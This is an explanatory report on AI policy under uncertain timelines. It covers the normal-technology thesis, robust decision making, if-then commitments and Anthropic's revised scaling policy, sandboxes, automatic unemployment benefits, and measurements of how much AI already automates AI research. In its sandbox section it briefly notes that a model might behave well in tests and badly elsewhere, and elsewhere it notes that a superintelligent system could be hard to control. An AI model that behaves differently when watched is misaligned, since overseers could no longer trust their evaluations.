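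Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The team acknowledges that its leaders are known for doubting rapid self-improvement. It recruited collaborators with other views, who still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or became stuck on their first ideas. The result is compatible with OpenAI's figures, because an agent that does well on a few hours of well-defined work can still be bad at deciding what to work on over a week.

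This gap in judgement would limit the speed of research even if AI became extremely fast at everything else. Suppose AI does half the work of a project a hundred times faster and people do the other half at their usual speed. The whole project would then be slightly less than twice as fast. But if companies can train agents to use better judgement, this limit will disappear, and the team does not know how soon that might happen.

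The claim about slow economic effects has held up better. The journalist Derek Thompson, who rejects the two authors' views on safety, agrees that American growth and employment look normal so far. Rising test scores do not refute the claim either, because the two authors have always said that methods could improve very quickly while the economy changed slowly. They have also always said that a disappointing model should not make anyone more sympathetic to their view.

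Narayanan and Kapoor have become more explicit about what would prove them wrong. In the 2025 guide, they wrote that their thesis applied even if AI learned to improve itself, but conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. In July 2026, Narayanan told a machine-learning conference that the framework was correct "unless and until" there was some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement (*What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan 2026). He still denied that any single lab achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

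Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan started a research organisation in November 2026 to study the bottlenecks between AI and its effects on society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they say they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to measure progress towards self-improvement. They criticise people who point to a bottleneck, such as clinical trials, and end the discussion there, because they want to know whether drug testing can become faster without becoming less safe. A government that took their advice would have a lot to do now, even if it expected the economy to change slowly.

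### Resilience instead of a forecast

A common way to choose a policy under uncertainty is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and pick the policy with the highest total. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is impossible for catastrophic risks from AI. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Nobody has comparable data on past AI catastrophes or a reliable model of future ones. Experts therefore rely on personal judgement, and their estimates can differ by a factor of ten or more.

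Some critics also object on political grounds, arguing that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Paying for better defences against the risks of AI does not restrict anyone, but requiring a licence to develop a model does. Licensing therefore needs a justification that people with different views about AI could accept.

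Someone who fears a rapid arrival can reply that doing without restrictions is also a bet, because if the danger is real, people who never accepted the risk will suffer from it. Narayanan and Kapoor also make some forecasts. They describe their account as the median outcome, and they warn that drastic measures will make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. How much weight to give that warning depends partly on how likely that outcome is.

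They would make resilience the main aim of policy. Resilience is a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, and governments have to build it before the harm occurs. They would counter AI-written phishing emails, for example, by improving spam filters, browsers and staff training. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketing department or a criminal, so they do not expect safeguards inside the model to stop the attack. They would counter biological weapons by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would also help against attackers who never used AI.

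Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, reject nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit how many people or countries can obtain powerful AI. Such attempts include licences for developing models and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They compare this approach with controls on nuclear weapons, which have required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Nuclear controls work at all because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to obtain. They argue that AI has no such physical bottleneck and that other countries can match the best models within months. If a leak or a cheaper training method defeats the controls, a country that has neglected its other defences will be badly exposed.

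They call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features it has, the stronger its justification must be. But they regard American chip export controls as modest, and think voluntary testing before release could give defenders useful time if companies do it well.

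Slow adoption offers no protection against attackers, who, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, can do damage without first reorganising a company or satisfying a regulator. In a 2025 essay, they expected automated searches for software flaws to favour defenders, who can examine their own systems first. A year later they still thought defenders had advantages, but warned that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders and put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. The flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had found by then make the warning credible.

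Resilience also takes time, and it needs far more people to act than a rule for a few AI companies does. Hospitals must repair their software, legislatures must provide money, and agencies must share information. The two authors admit that the American federal government is bad at this work. They conclude that it should improve, since it will need the same abilities for every later technology. But if AI researchers arrive in two years, much of the work will not be finished, and a few months of restricted access could be very valuable.

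The two approaches can also conflict directly. Narayanan and Kapoor say that most resilience measures, such as early-warning systems and whistleblower protection, would help in any future. But encouraging open-weight models, which spreads power and gives more defenders access to good tools, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend doing it cautiously and being ready to change course. This advice is hard to follow because a government cannot recall a model once people around the world have copied it.

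### Neglect of the present, hype and regulatory capture

A focus on AGI also draws money and attention away from what AI can already do, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025. The normal-technology view supports this argument, because if adoption is the slow stage, a country gains more from spreading existing AI than from being first with the next model. To help AI spread, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest training workers, publishing government data and improving the electricity grid. They also think researchers study how models could help attackers but learn too little about how attackers actually use them. If AI is a normal technology, they consider the risk that it may worsen discrimination, surveillance and inequality more important than the catastrophic risks.

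Planning for rapid arrival need not displace this work. Governments need technical experts and incident reports to deal with both current and future systems. A review in the legal journal *Jotwell* points out that the case against early AGI laws does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes, so a legislature can accept that case and still regulate those harms. The two kinds of work compete most for scarce resources, such as a legislature's time. Even then, a severe and irreversible danger might deserve priority over a smaller existing one.

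Another objection, made in the paper *Deep Hype* (August 2025), is that forecasts of AGI serve the people who make them. A company can raise more money if it convinces investors that it will soon automate research, and it will find it easier to meet ministers if it convinces them too. Such claims can be hard for outsiders to check when the company keeps the evidence to itself, as with Google's announcement about its operating system.

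A motive to exaggerate is a reason to look for independent evidence, but it does not make a forecast false. Some people with no AI product to sell also expect rapid progress. One of them, Kokotajlo, published predictions in 2021 of what AI would be like by 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with him about nearly all the implications, call his technical predictions "eerily accurate". They add that he was mostly wrong about the effects on society, which he has conceded. His record supports taking technical forecasts seriously but being more sceptical of forecasts of social change.

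The last objection is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, was among those who argued in 2026 that rules written for the rapid-arrival scenario would favour the largest companies. Small companies, unlike large ones, cannot spread the cost of lawyers and safety tests over billions of dollars of sales. A ban on open-weight models would also remove free alternatives to the largest companies' products. Narayanan and Kapoor add that when most software depends on the same few models, one security flaw can affect all of it, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

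Lawmakers can reduce the problem by exempting small developers, as Anthropic's proposed framework does with its thresholds for revenue and research spending. The public has also often needed safety rules that large companies could afford. Narayanan and Kapoor cite meatpacking, steamboats and aviation, where firms competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the cost. The objection is therefore much stronger against licences and bans on open-weight models than against disclosure or independent audits. However, exemptions for small companies would not help a large developer of open-weight models, one of the few competitors that the leading companies have reason to fear.

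## Policies meant to work whether AI researchers arrive soon or late

Supporters and critics of planning for a rapid arrival already agree on some measures, such as hiring technical experts into government and auditing AI developers. A government that wants more such measures can draw on research into deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on the probabilities or the right model. Much of that research grew out of problems such as water supply and climate change.

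### Testing a plan against many futures

Planners usually decide what the future will probably be like, choose the policy that does best in it, and then check how much that choice depends on the forecast. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, argues that seeking predictions can be counterproductive, and sometimes dangerous, when the world is changing fast.

Robust decision making, the method he and his colleagues at RAND use instead, starts with a proposed policy. Analysts list the uncertain factors and the range of values each might take, then combine these values into many possible futures. They run a computer model of the policy in each future and record whether it meets its goals. Then they look for what the failures have in common. For example, a water plan might fail only when a long drought coincides with fast population growth. The analysts revise the plan to deal with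 that combination, often by adding a step that takes effect only if a warning sign appears, and test it again.

RAND researchers ran the Colorado River managers' simulation model through 24,000 possible futures. They scored the results on 26 measures, which covered energy and recreation as well as water supply, and compared the existing plan with strategies that changed as conditions did.

The analysts consider probabilities last, when they ask how likely the bad futures would have to be for a more expensive plan to be worth its price. An example with invented costs shows how this could work for AI.

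| Policy | Cost if AI researchers arrive early | Cost if they arrive late |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 |
| Build testing capacity now | 40 | 5 |
| License all advanced models now | 20 | 50 |

Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 40% chance of an early arrival. Building testing capacity would cost 19 on average, compared with 40 for waiting, even though a late arrival is more likely and waiting is the best policy for it. Capacity has the lowest average cost for any probability of early arrival between about 8% and 69%, so officials with very different forecasts could agree on it. It also limits regret, the difference between what a policy costs and what the best policy for that future would have cost. The greatest possible regret is 20 for capacity, 50 for licensing and 80 for waiting.

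The weak point is that a ministry would have to fill in the table by judgement. Engineers can calculate how much water a dry decade would leave in a reservoir, but nobody has a comparable model that links the size of a testing agency to the number of disasters it would prevent. Critics who think the probability of an AI catastrophe is unknowable could fairly add that how much damage it would do is not much easier to know. The exercise is still useful for finding out which guess the decision depends on. People may also want different things from a policy, and Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes a method that judges plans against several objectives at once.

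Governments have so far mostly done the first part, which is listing possible futures. In 2023 the British Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030, including one in which AI disappoints and another in which very capable systems behave unpredictably. The OECD published four scenarios in 2026, in which progress up to 2030 stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The US defence authorisation act for 2026 ordered the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, whose work includes AGI.

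In a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman asked whether AI will progress to superintelligence or level off, whether rivals can easily copy each breakthrough, and whether China is really racing to be first. With two possible answers to each question, there are eight possible worlds. It is easier to test policies against these worlds than against a list of dates. Export controls on chips, for instance, could preserve a lead for years if breakthroughs are hard to copy, but would achieve much less if a rival could copy them easily.

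### Which policies depend on the date

Sarma and colleagues sort AI policies in a similar way, but by argument instead of simulation. The government investments they consider robust are technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking what those systems can do, and forums for international coordination. These should keep their value even if a new kind of AI replaces today's models, because a team that has learned to test one kind of system can more easily learn to test the next.

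Timeline-contingent policies make sense only if AI arrives early, or only if it arrives late. Strict near-term safety requirements assume an early arrival. Waiting to see what happens to jobs assumes a later one, although people who favour waiting may not think of it as a bet on timing. Sarma and colleagues ask governments to state such assumptions openly and to set out how they will revisit them.

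The essay *Radical Optionality* bases its strategy on this distinction. It recommends avoiding overregulation in the short term while giving the government the information and legal authority to regulate competently later, if necessary. Like McAfee's plan for a quick response, this requires access to the companies' models. If a developer refuses, the government must either compel it, which is itself a form of regulation, or go without knowing what the model can do.

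Security measures should respond to demonstrated capabilities. Sarma and colleagues would plan them for the shorter of the plausible timelines, because building an evaluation laboratory too soon does far less harm than being unprepared for a dangerous capability. Officials also have to ask whether a demonstrated capability would help a real attacker, who may still lack materials or be stopped by existing defences.

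Governments should continue to support research, training and computing infrastructure whatever the latest forecast is. Research programmes take years to produce results, so a government that started and stopped them as expectations changed would pay for many programmes that produced little.

Governments can wait to see AI's effects on work before changing labour policy, but the means of responding must already exist. Retraining places and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs can take years of legislation and administrative work to set up. This approach also relies on disruption taking years. If AI replaced a large share of office work within months, retraining might fail because there would be few comparable jobs to retrain for.

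### Triggers for review and triggers for action

A trigger is an observable event, chosen in advance, that starts a policy or its review. Sarma and colleagues suggest that once AI can complete several-week software projects on its own, or has substantially automated more than half of AI research, governments should reconsider any plan that assumes a late arrival.

They are wary of tripwires that would trigger a response automatically. AI has passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests meant to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone of this kind led to a dramatic change in policy. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, people argue about what they mean once AI seems to have reached them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw.

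Their own 50% threshold has this problem, because two honest officials could disagree about whether it had been reached. The 46% that OpenAI reported for its agents looks close, but it is a success rate on tasks of a certain length. AI's share of all research could be much higher or lower, depending on whether one counts hours, tasks or important ideas.

The history of ignored milestones is weaker evidence against tripwires than it seems, because no government had promised to act when a model passed the bar exam. But if a tripwire only starts a review, officials can hold the review and decide to wait again.

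Whichever kind of policy a government chooses, it needs up-to-date information. The *International AI Safety Report*, an annual assessment by a large group of researchers, was published in January 2025 and needed two updates that year. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow if very capable systems arrived in the late 2020s. They want governments to continuously track several imperfect measures, including the length of tasks agents can complete, results on private tests and researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them. The most useful measure would be how much AI is speeding up AI research, but AI companies hold that information and may not want to share it.

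Sarma and colleagues also admit that much of the preparation in their programme would not be ready in time if AGI arrives within one to four years, as some leaders of AI companies expect. They treat this as a reason to start at once and to put quick measures first.

It also shows that a robust policy can fail in the scenario that worries people most. Suppose the testing agency in the table is only half built when AI researchers arrive, and the loss from that outcome is 90 instead of 40. Building capacity then has the lowest expected loss only if the chance of an early arrival is between about 33% and 39%. Waiting is better below that range, and licensing is better above it. There is no longer wide agreement on building capacity, so a government that wants to rely on it has to know how fast it can build it.

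### If-then commitments

AI companies have tried a version of the automatic tripwire. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, it will delay release, or even further development, until certain protections are in place. A regulator could impose the same rule.

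Karnofsky's main example is a model that can act as an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. He imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no specialist knowledge. The tripwire is a model whose advice would give this person a substantial chance (for example, more than 10%) of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer could then release the model only if even a determined user would reliably fail to get this advice from it. The developer would also have to protect the model's weights well enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer unable to do both should not even store the model.

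This is attractive under uncertainty because people can accept it without agreeing on when the capability will arrive. Those who think it is imminent expect strong protections soon, while those who think it is decades away expect the policy to require little more than some tests.

The tests are the hard part. The most direct test would give novices a model and see whether they could build a weapon, but nobody can run that test. Researchers can instead set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with harmless materials, but these trials are slow and expensive. Most developers in 2024 therefore used quick tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to be much help to a terrorist, but one that does well isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may only be good at answering questions.

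Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. After two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) reported some successes. The policy led Anthropic's staff to build better filters for weapons-related requests and answers, and in May 2025 the company turned on its stricter safeguards for the relevant models. Such policies also helped shape the transparency laws in California and New York and similar rules in the European Union.

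But the thresholds proved much more ambiguous than the company had expected. Its models eventually passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high either. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

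The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act as well. But the evidence was so uncertain that the company had only a weak case, and the American government was more interested in competitiveness. Some of the protections planned for later models may also be more than any single company can provide. In earlier research, RAND had judged that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible" and would likely need help from national security agencies.

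In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the plans in the policy are public goals, which the company will grade itself on but does not treat as binding. The company also promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and to have outside experts review it in some circumstances.

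Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it will not follow in practice, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, supported the revision. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he recalls that the original aim was to make companies work urgently on protections, which required only that falling short would be embarrassing. This pressure is weaker once a company has shown that it can rewrite the standard before it falls short.

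The record partly supports RAND's warning about tripwires. Ambiguity alone did not defeat the commitment, though. When biology results were unclear, Anthropic applied the safeguards as if its models had crossed the threshold, which it could do because the safeguards were not too burdensome. The commitments gave way where keeping them might have meant stopping while competitors continued. Karnofsky had expected this in 2024, when he wrote that nobody should count on voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities. He suggested an escape clause for a developer whose less careful rivals were close to overtaking it.

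A law covering all developers would remove much of that competitive pressure within one country, though it would not make the tests clearer. In 2024, Karnofsky thought regulators might be able to write rules from well-tested commitments in about two years. The laws passed since mainly require companies to publish a plan and let them choose most of what it contains. If-then rules work best for disasters that someone can prevent at a definite point, and poorly for harm that builds up through thousands of small incidents.

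### Regulatory sandboxes

Tests before release reveal little about how hospitals, banks or schools will use a model. Ajay Agrawal and Joshua Gans, economists at the University of Toronto, think governments should help people learn this faster. Their essay appeared in December 2025 in *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2*, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's collection on the economics of transformative AI.

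The essay summarised by Wladawsky-Berger (2026) predicts a "genius supply shock", in which expert-level problem-solving suddenly becomes cheap and plentiful. Much of it would go unused at first. An AI system might propose a thousand improvements to a factory or a hospital, but the organisation can adopt them only as quickly as it can check which ones work. An idea that is persuasive on paper can fail because the data are poor or staff do not use it as intended.

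Companies will probably run fewer of these trials than is best for society. A firm that pays to discover a good use of AI will want to keep the discovery to itself, so others have to repeat the work. In medicine and finance, cautious regulators with long queues of applications may delay or reject trials. Fear of more capable systems could also lead governments to restrict experiments just when there is more to learn from them.

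Agrawal and Gans therefore propose regulatory sandboxes and regulatory holidays, according to Project Liberty's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases "The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2"*. A holiday suspends certain rules for a time. In a sandbox, chosen organisations try out a new technology under supervision, usually with lighter enforcement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* adds that lessons from sandboxes are supposed to inform later rules.

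Regulatory sandboxes could be useful on either timeline. If change is slow, they help existing AI spread. If it is fast, regulators will have at least some experience of supervising AI before the most capable systems reach them. But that experience may soon be out of date. A health ministry would learn little from a trial of a tool that drafts medical notes about how to supervise a system that designs and runs its own drug research.

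Evidence from existing sandboxes is limited. Britain's financial regulator launched its sandbox for financial technology about a decade ago, and many countries copied it. Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, finds that available studies show benefits for participating firms, but do not show whether sandboxes improved regulation or whether the resulting products benefited anyone else. This gap is serious because the main justification for sandboxes is public learning.

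Utah has a sandbox specifically for AI, in which a state office grants relief from rules to one company at a time. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Learning from Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* argues that this is a reasonable way to run a pilot, but that it risks favouring particular companies and requires too much paperwork to work on a large scale. It says states should later move away from waivers for individual companies.

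A sandbox can also make the rules stricter. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) presents an economic model in which developers and the regulator disagree about how much harm a new system might do. The standard remedy, a tax equal to the harm, does not give the best result because the regulator cannot see what each developer believes. In the model, the regulator does better by first choosing whether to allow immediate release or require a sandbox trial. After a trial, it uses the results to decide whether to release the system to the public or withdraw it.

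The conclusion depends on the trial revealing the danger and on the regulator being able to withdraw the system afterwards. Both conditions are plausible for a hospital tool, but much less so for a model that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere, or for one whose weights people have already downloaded. Agrawal and Gans want sandboxes so that organisations can use AI sooner, whereas Guerreiro and colleagues would use them to hold some systems back. A minister who announces support for sandboxes could therefore mean either policy.

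### Unemployment support that expands automatically

The United States already has a trigger for extending unemployment support: the Extended Benefits programme, created in 1970, lengthens unemployment insurance when a state's unemployment is high. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) notes that this trigger can activate late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. The framework proposes making the extension automatic and uniform across states. Its wider plan increases support in three stages, as unemployment reaches about 5%, then about 10%, then rises above any historical peak.

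Suppose a new law adds 13 weeks of unemployment benefits in every state once the national unemployment rate averages 6.5% over three months. Many states would need to replace their old computer systems before that happened. During the pandemic, these systems couldn't handle the number of claims, and the states took months to carry out emergency extensions and paid out billions of dollars improperly. Federal agencies would also need better and faster statistics. Anthropic also wants a small government unit to track AI's spread through the economy and look for early signs of trouble. All of this would be useful in an ordinary recession, so it would be worthwhile even if AI never causes mass unemployment.

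The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force that has no job and is looking for one. It is familiar and regularly published, but it doesn't count people who have stopped looking or show when people with jobs earn less or work fewer hours. It may also barely change after a severe shock to one occupation. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so if 500,000 programmers lost their jobs and found no others, the national rate would rise by only 0.3 percentage points. Anthropic therefore wants governments to watch wages, underemployment and labour force participation as well.

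A more specific indicator could count only jobs lost to AI. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) moves partly in this direction. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Warns AI Could Hit Jobs, Taxes, and Society All at Once*, its policy ideas include safety nets that expand automatically when disruption from AI crosses a pre-set threshold. But employers rarely dismiss people for a single reason, so an official would have to estimate how many jobs there would have been without AI, as the Federal Reserve researchers did for programmers, and then decide which claimants would have held the half-million missing jobs.

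The Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* objects to another part of the proposal, which ties help to displacement in particular industries. It compares this with Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct American programme whose strict eligibility rules limited its reach. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues that nobody knows which workers AI will affect, so a government might design a scheme for people starting their careers and then find that mid-career workers needed it more. Both objections favour a general trigger, because workers who lose their jobs need income whether the cause was AI, a recession or poor management.

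A false alarm would not be very expensive. If unemployment rose above the threshold temporarily and a million people drew an extra $400 a week for the full 13 weeks, the government would spend $5.2 billion, mostly on people who were out of work. The main worry is that longer benefits might discourage people from looking for a job, but the research Anthropic cites found little of this during the Great Recession and the pandemic.

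If extra weeks of benefits don't start when they should, people run out of benefits before they find work. Their households then cut spending sharply, and other welfare programmes make up only part of the loss. The businesses they bought from lose income too. This comparison favours a fairly low threshold for starting the extra weeks.

Policies should not all depend on the same threshold. Anthropic would support regulation to slow the rate at which firms displace workers if unemployment reached around 10%. Acting on a false alarm could delay useful technology across the economy, so a government should want more evidence than a single number before it regulates. Some support has to start before any threshold is reached. For example, Anthropic proposes investment accounts that would give Americans a share in economic growth, and these would take years to be worth much.

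Even with a well-chosen trigger, officials will not know how long the problem will last. *Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025) recommends flexible support because AI might cause a short rise in unemployment or a permanent shortage of jobs. In a short crisis, the aim is to replace lost income while helping people into new work. If jobs remain scarce everywhere, it matters much less whether benefits discourage people from looking for work. A measure that helps in one case can even do harm in the other. Anthropic warns that some temporary schemes could make a permanent change worse by tying people's income more tightly to employment.

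The law therefore needs rules for changing or ending the support, as well as starting it. Extra weeks could stop once unemployment had stayed below the line for several months. If it stayed above the line for two years, Congress would have to consider whether it was still dealing with a temporary shock. Anthropic suggests that payments should move towards a common minimum as extensions lengthen, because it becomes harder to justify paying people according to wages they earned years ago.

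## How soon AI researchers may come and how far forecasts can be trusted

Even a policy meant for many possible futures needs some idea of how likely each one is. Forecasters estimate when AI researchers will arrive by asking experts, running markets and forecasting competitions, modelling the growth of computing power, or extending trends in what AI can do. Their forecasts range from next year to the next century, partly because they are predicting different things.

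### Experts and forecasting markets

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in October 2025, reports a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of thousands of published AI researchers. The median dates were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues point out that a similar survey a year earlier had produced 2060 and 2164. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and the medians fell by 13 and 48 years. Shifts that large suggest that the respondents had no firm basis for either date.

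The method assumes that people who build AI can also predict when it will reach a distant goal. They know today's systems well, but none of them has a checkable record of predicting AGI. A 2015 analysis of old predictions by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found that forecasters tend to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they make the prediction, although there were few predictions to analyse. The 2023 forecast of 2047 falls within that range, at 24 years away.

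The survey records what researchers thought in 2023, and even some later forecasts already look too slow. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. A median can also hide wide disagreement. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a quarter of the expert panel gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%.

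Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus combine many people's predictions, on the assumption that individual errors will largely cancel out, and reward accuracy. They react to news much faster than an annual survey. The median date for AGI on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. But a platform has to define AGI by a test whose result can be checked, and passing a specific test is usually easier than doing "most economically valuable work", so its dates are probably too early for AGI in the broader sense. Real-money markets attract few traders for distant dates, because most people don't want to tie up their savings for decades, so a rich person with an interest in AI could move the price.

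### Computing power and task length

Models of computing power start from quantities that engineers can measure. Ajeya Cotra built the most influential one in 2020 for the foundation Open Philanthropy. It uses estimates of the human brain's computation as a guide to how much a machine would need, then projects when that much will be available. Her median date was around 2050. According to Sarma and colleagues, analysts who updated similar models with more recent trends got a central date of about 2030.

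The step from computing power to ability is doubtful. Nobody has shown that a machine with as much computation as a brain could do what a brain does, and estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude. These differences can greatly change the forecast date. Since 2010, developers have multiplied the computation in their biggest training runs by about four to six each year. If it grows fivefold each year, a system that needs 1,000 times today's computation is a little over four years away. One that needs 100,000 times as much would be about seven years away at that rate, but training runs will probably stop growing at roughly 10,000 times their present size. The system could then be delayed by decades unless better algorithms made up the difference.

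Tom Davidson added a feedback loop to this approach in 2023. AI that does part of the research speeds up progress, and the better AI that results can do a larger part. In his model, it takes only a few years to get from AI that slightly accelerates research to AI that can replace the researchers, under a wide range of assumptions. The result depends mainly on how quickly AI takes over research tasks, which was largely guesswork when he built the model.

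METR, a non-profit organisation, measures AI abilities directly by giving the same tasks to skilled people and to AI systems. It uses the time people need as a measure of each task's difficulty. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how this puts very different tests on one scale. The original study combined single steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds with problems on which an expert can usually make progress in eight hours. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human time, that it has a 50% chance of completing.

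From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew by a factor of 3.3 a year. After METR revised its tests in 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at a factor of ten a year. In April 2026, the best models reached a horizon of three hours on a stricter standard that requires success 80% of the time. If this horizon doubles every seven months, it will reach 160 hours, or a month of full-time work, in the summer of 2029. If it grows tenfold a year, it will get there around the end of 2027.

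Neither date forecasts when AI researchers will arrive, because the tasks are tidier than real research. *Second Thoughts* argued in 2025 that METR's study provided little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts. According to the forum post, the faster trend is a sign that AGI may be about three years away, but the trend will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets. All extrapolation assumes that whatever drove the trend will continue, so it can't predict a plateau or a breakthrough.

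### How much AI research AI already does

Since Davidson built his model, AI companies have begun to publish figures on the automation of their own research. Many of these figures measure how much the companies use AI rather than how much they gain from it.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day to its products and tools as in 2024. The figure counts lines of code, many of which a person might have written more briefly or not at all, and Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. OpenAI measures how long its agents run. By October 2026, they were running for 5.7 workdays per researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May, but a workday here means eight hours of operation, whatever the agent achieves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported three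 agent days for every human day. That figure also measured running time, so it did not mean three times as much research.

OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration*, also measures whether agents finish their work. Besides the 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours, it gives a rate of 35% on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. However, researchers decide which tasks to hand over. The rate will rise even without better agents if researchers have learned what agents are good at, and it will understate the agents' improvement if researchers now hand over more ambitious tasks.

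OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research staff how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. If a team's output is proportional to its size, a team that would accept this trade is about 1.7 times as productive with agents as without them. This estimate is rough because the question was hypothetical.

Most research ideas still come from people. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of the researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

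For a forecast, the most useful thing to measure is whether the models themselves are improving faster. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of Anthropic after 11 weeks with the company's internal data and about 15 interviews with staff. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes its main findings. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

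Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. Outsiders cannot examine the best evidence because Anthropic removed most of it from the public version. METR takes no payment for such work, but AI companies give it access to their models.

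Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure in informal polls, estimating on average that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. In May, it had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing. Even an accurate personal estimate would not apply to the whole company, since an engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

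Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion in October. Its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, according to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). The company had consulted 12 senior managers and specialists. AI wrote over 75% of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed work by a person. An internal index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. This is 30% faster, which is the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. The difference was not statistically significant, so it could be chance, but the result doesn't rule out acceleration either.

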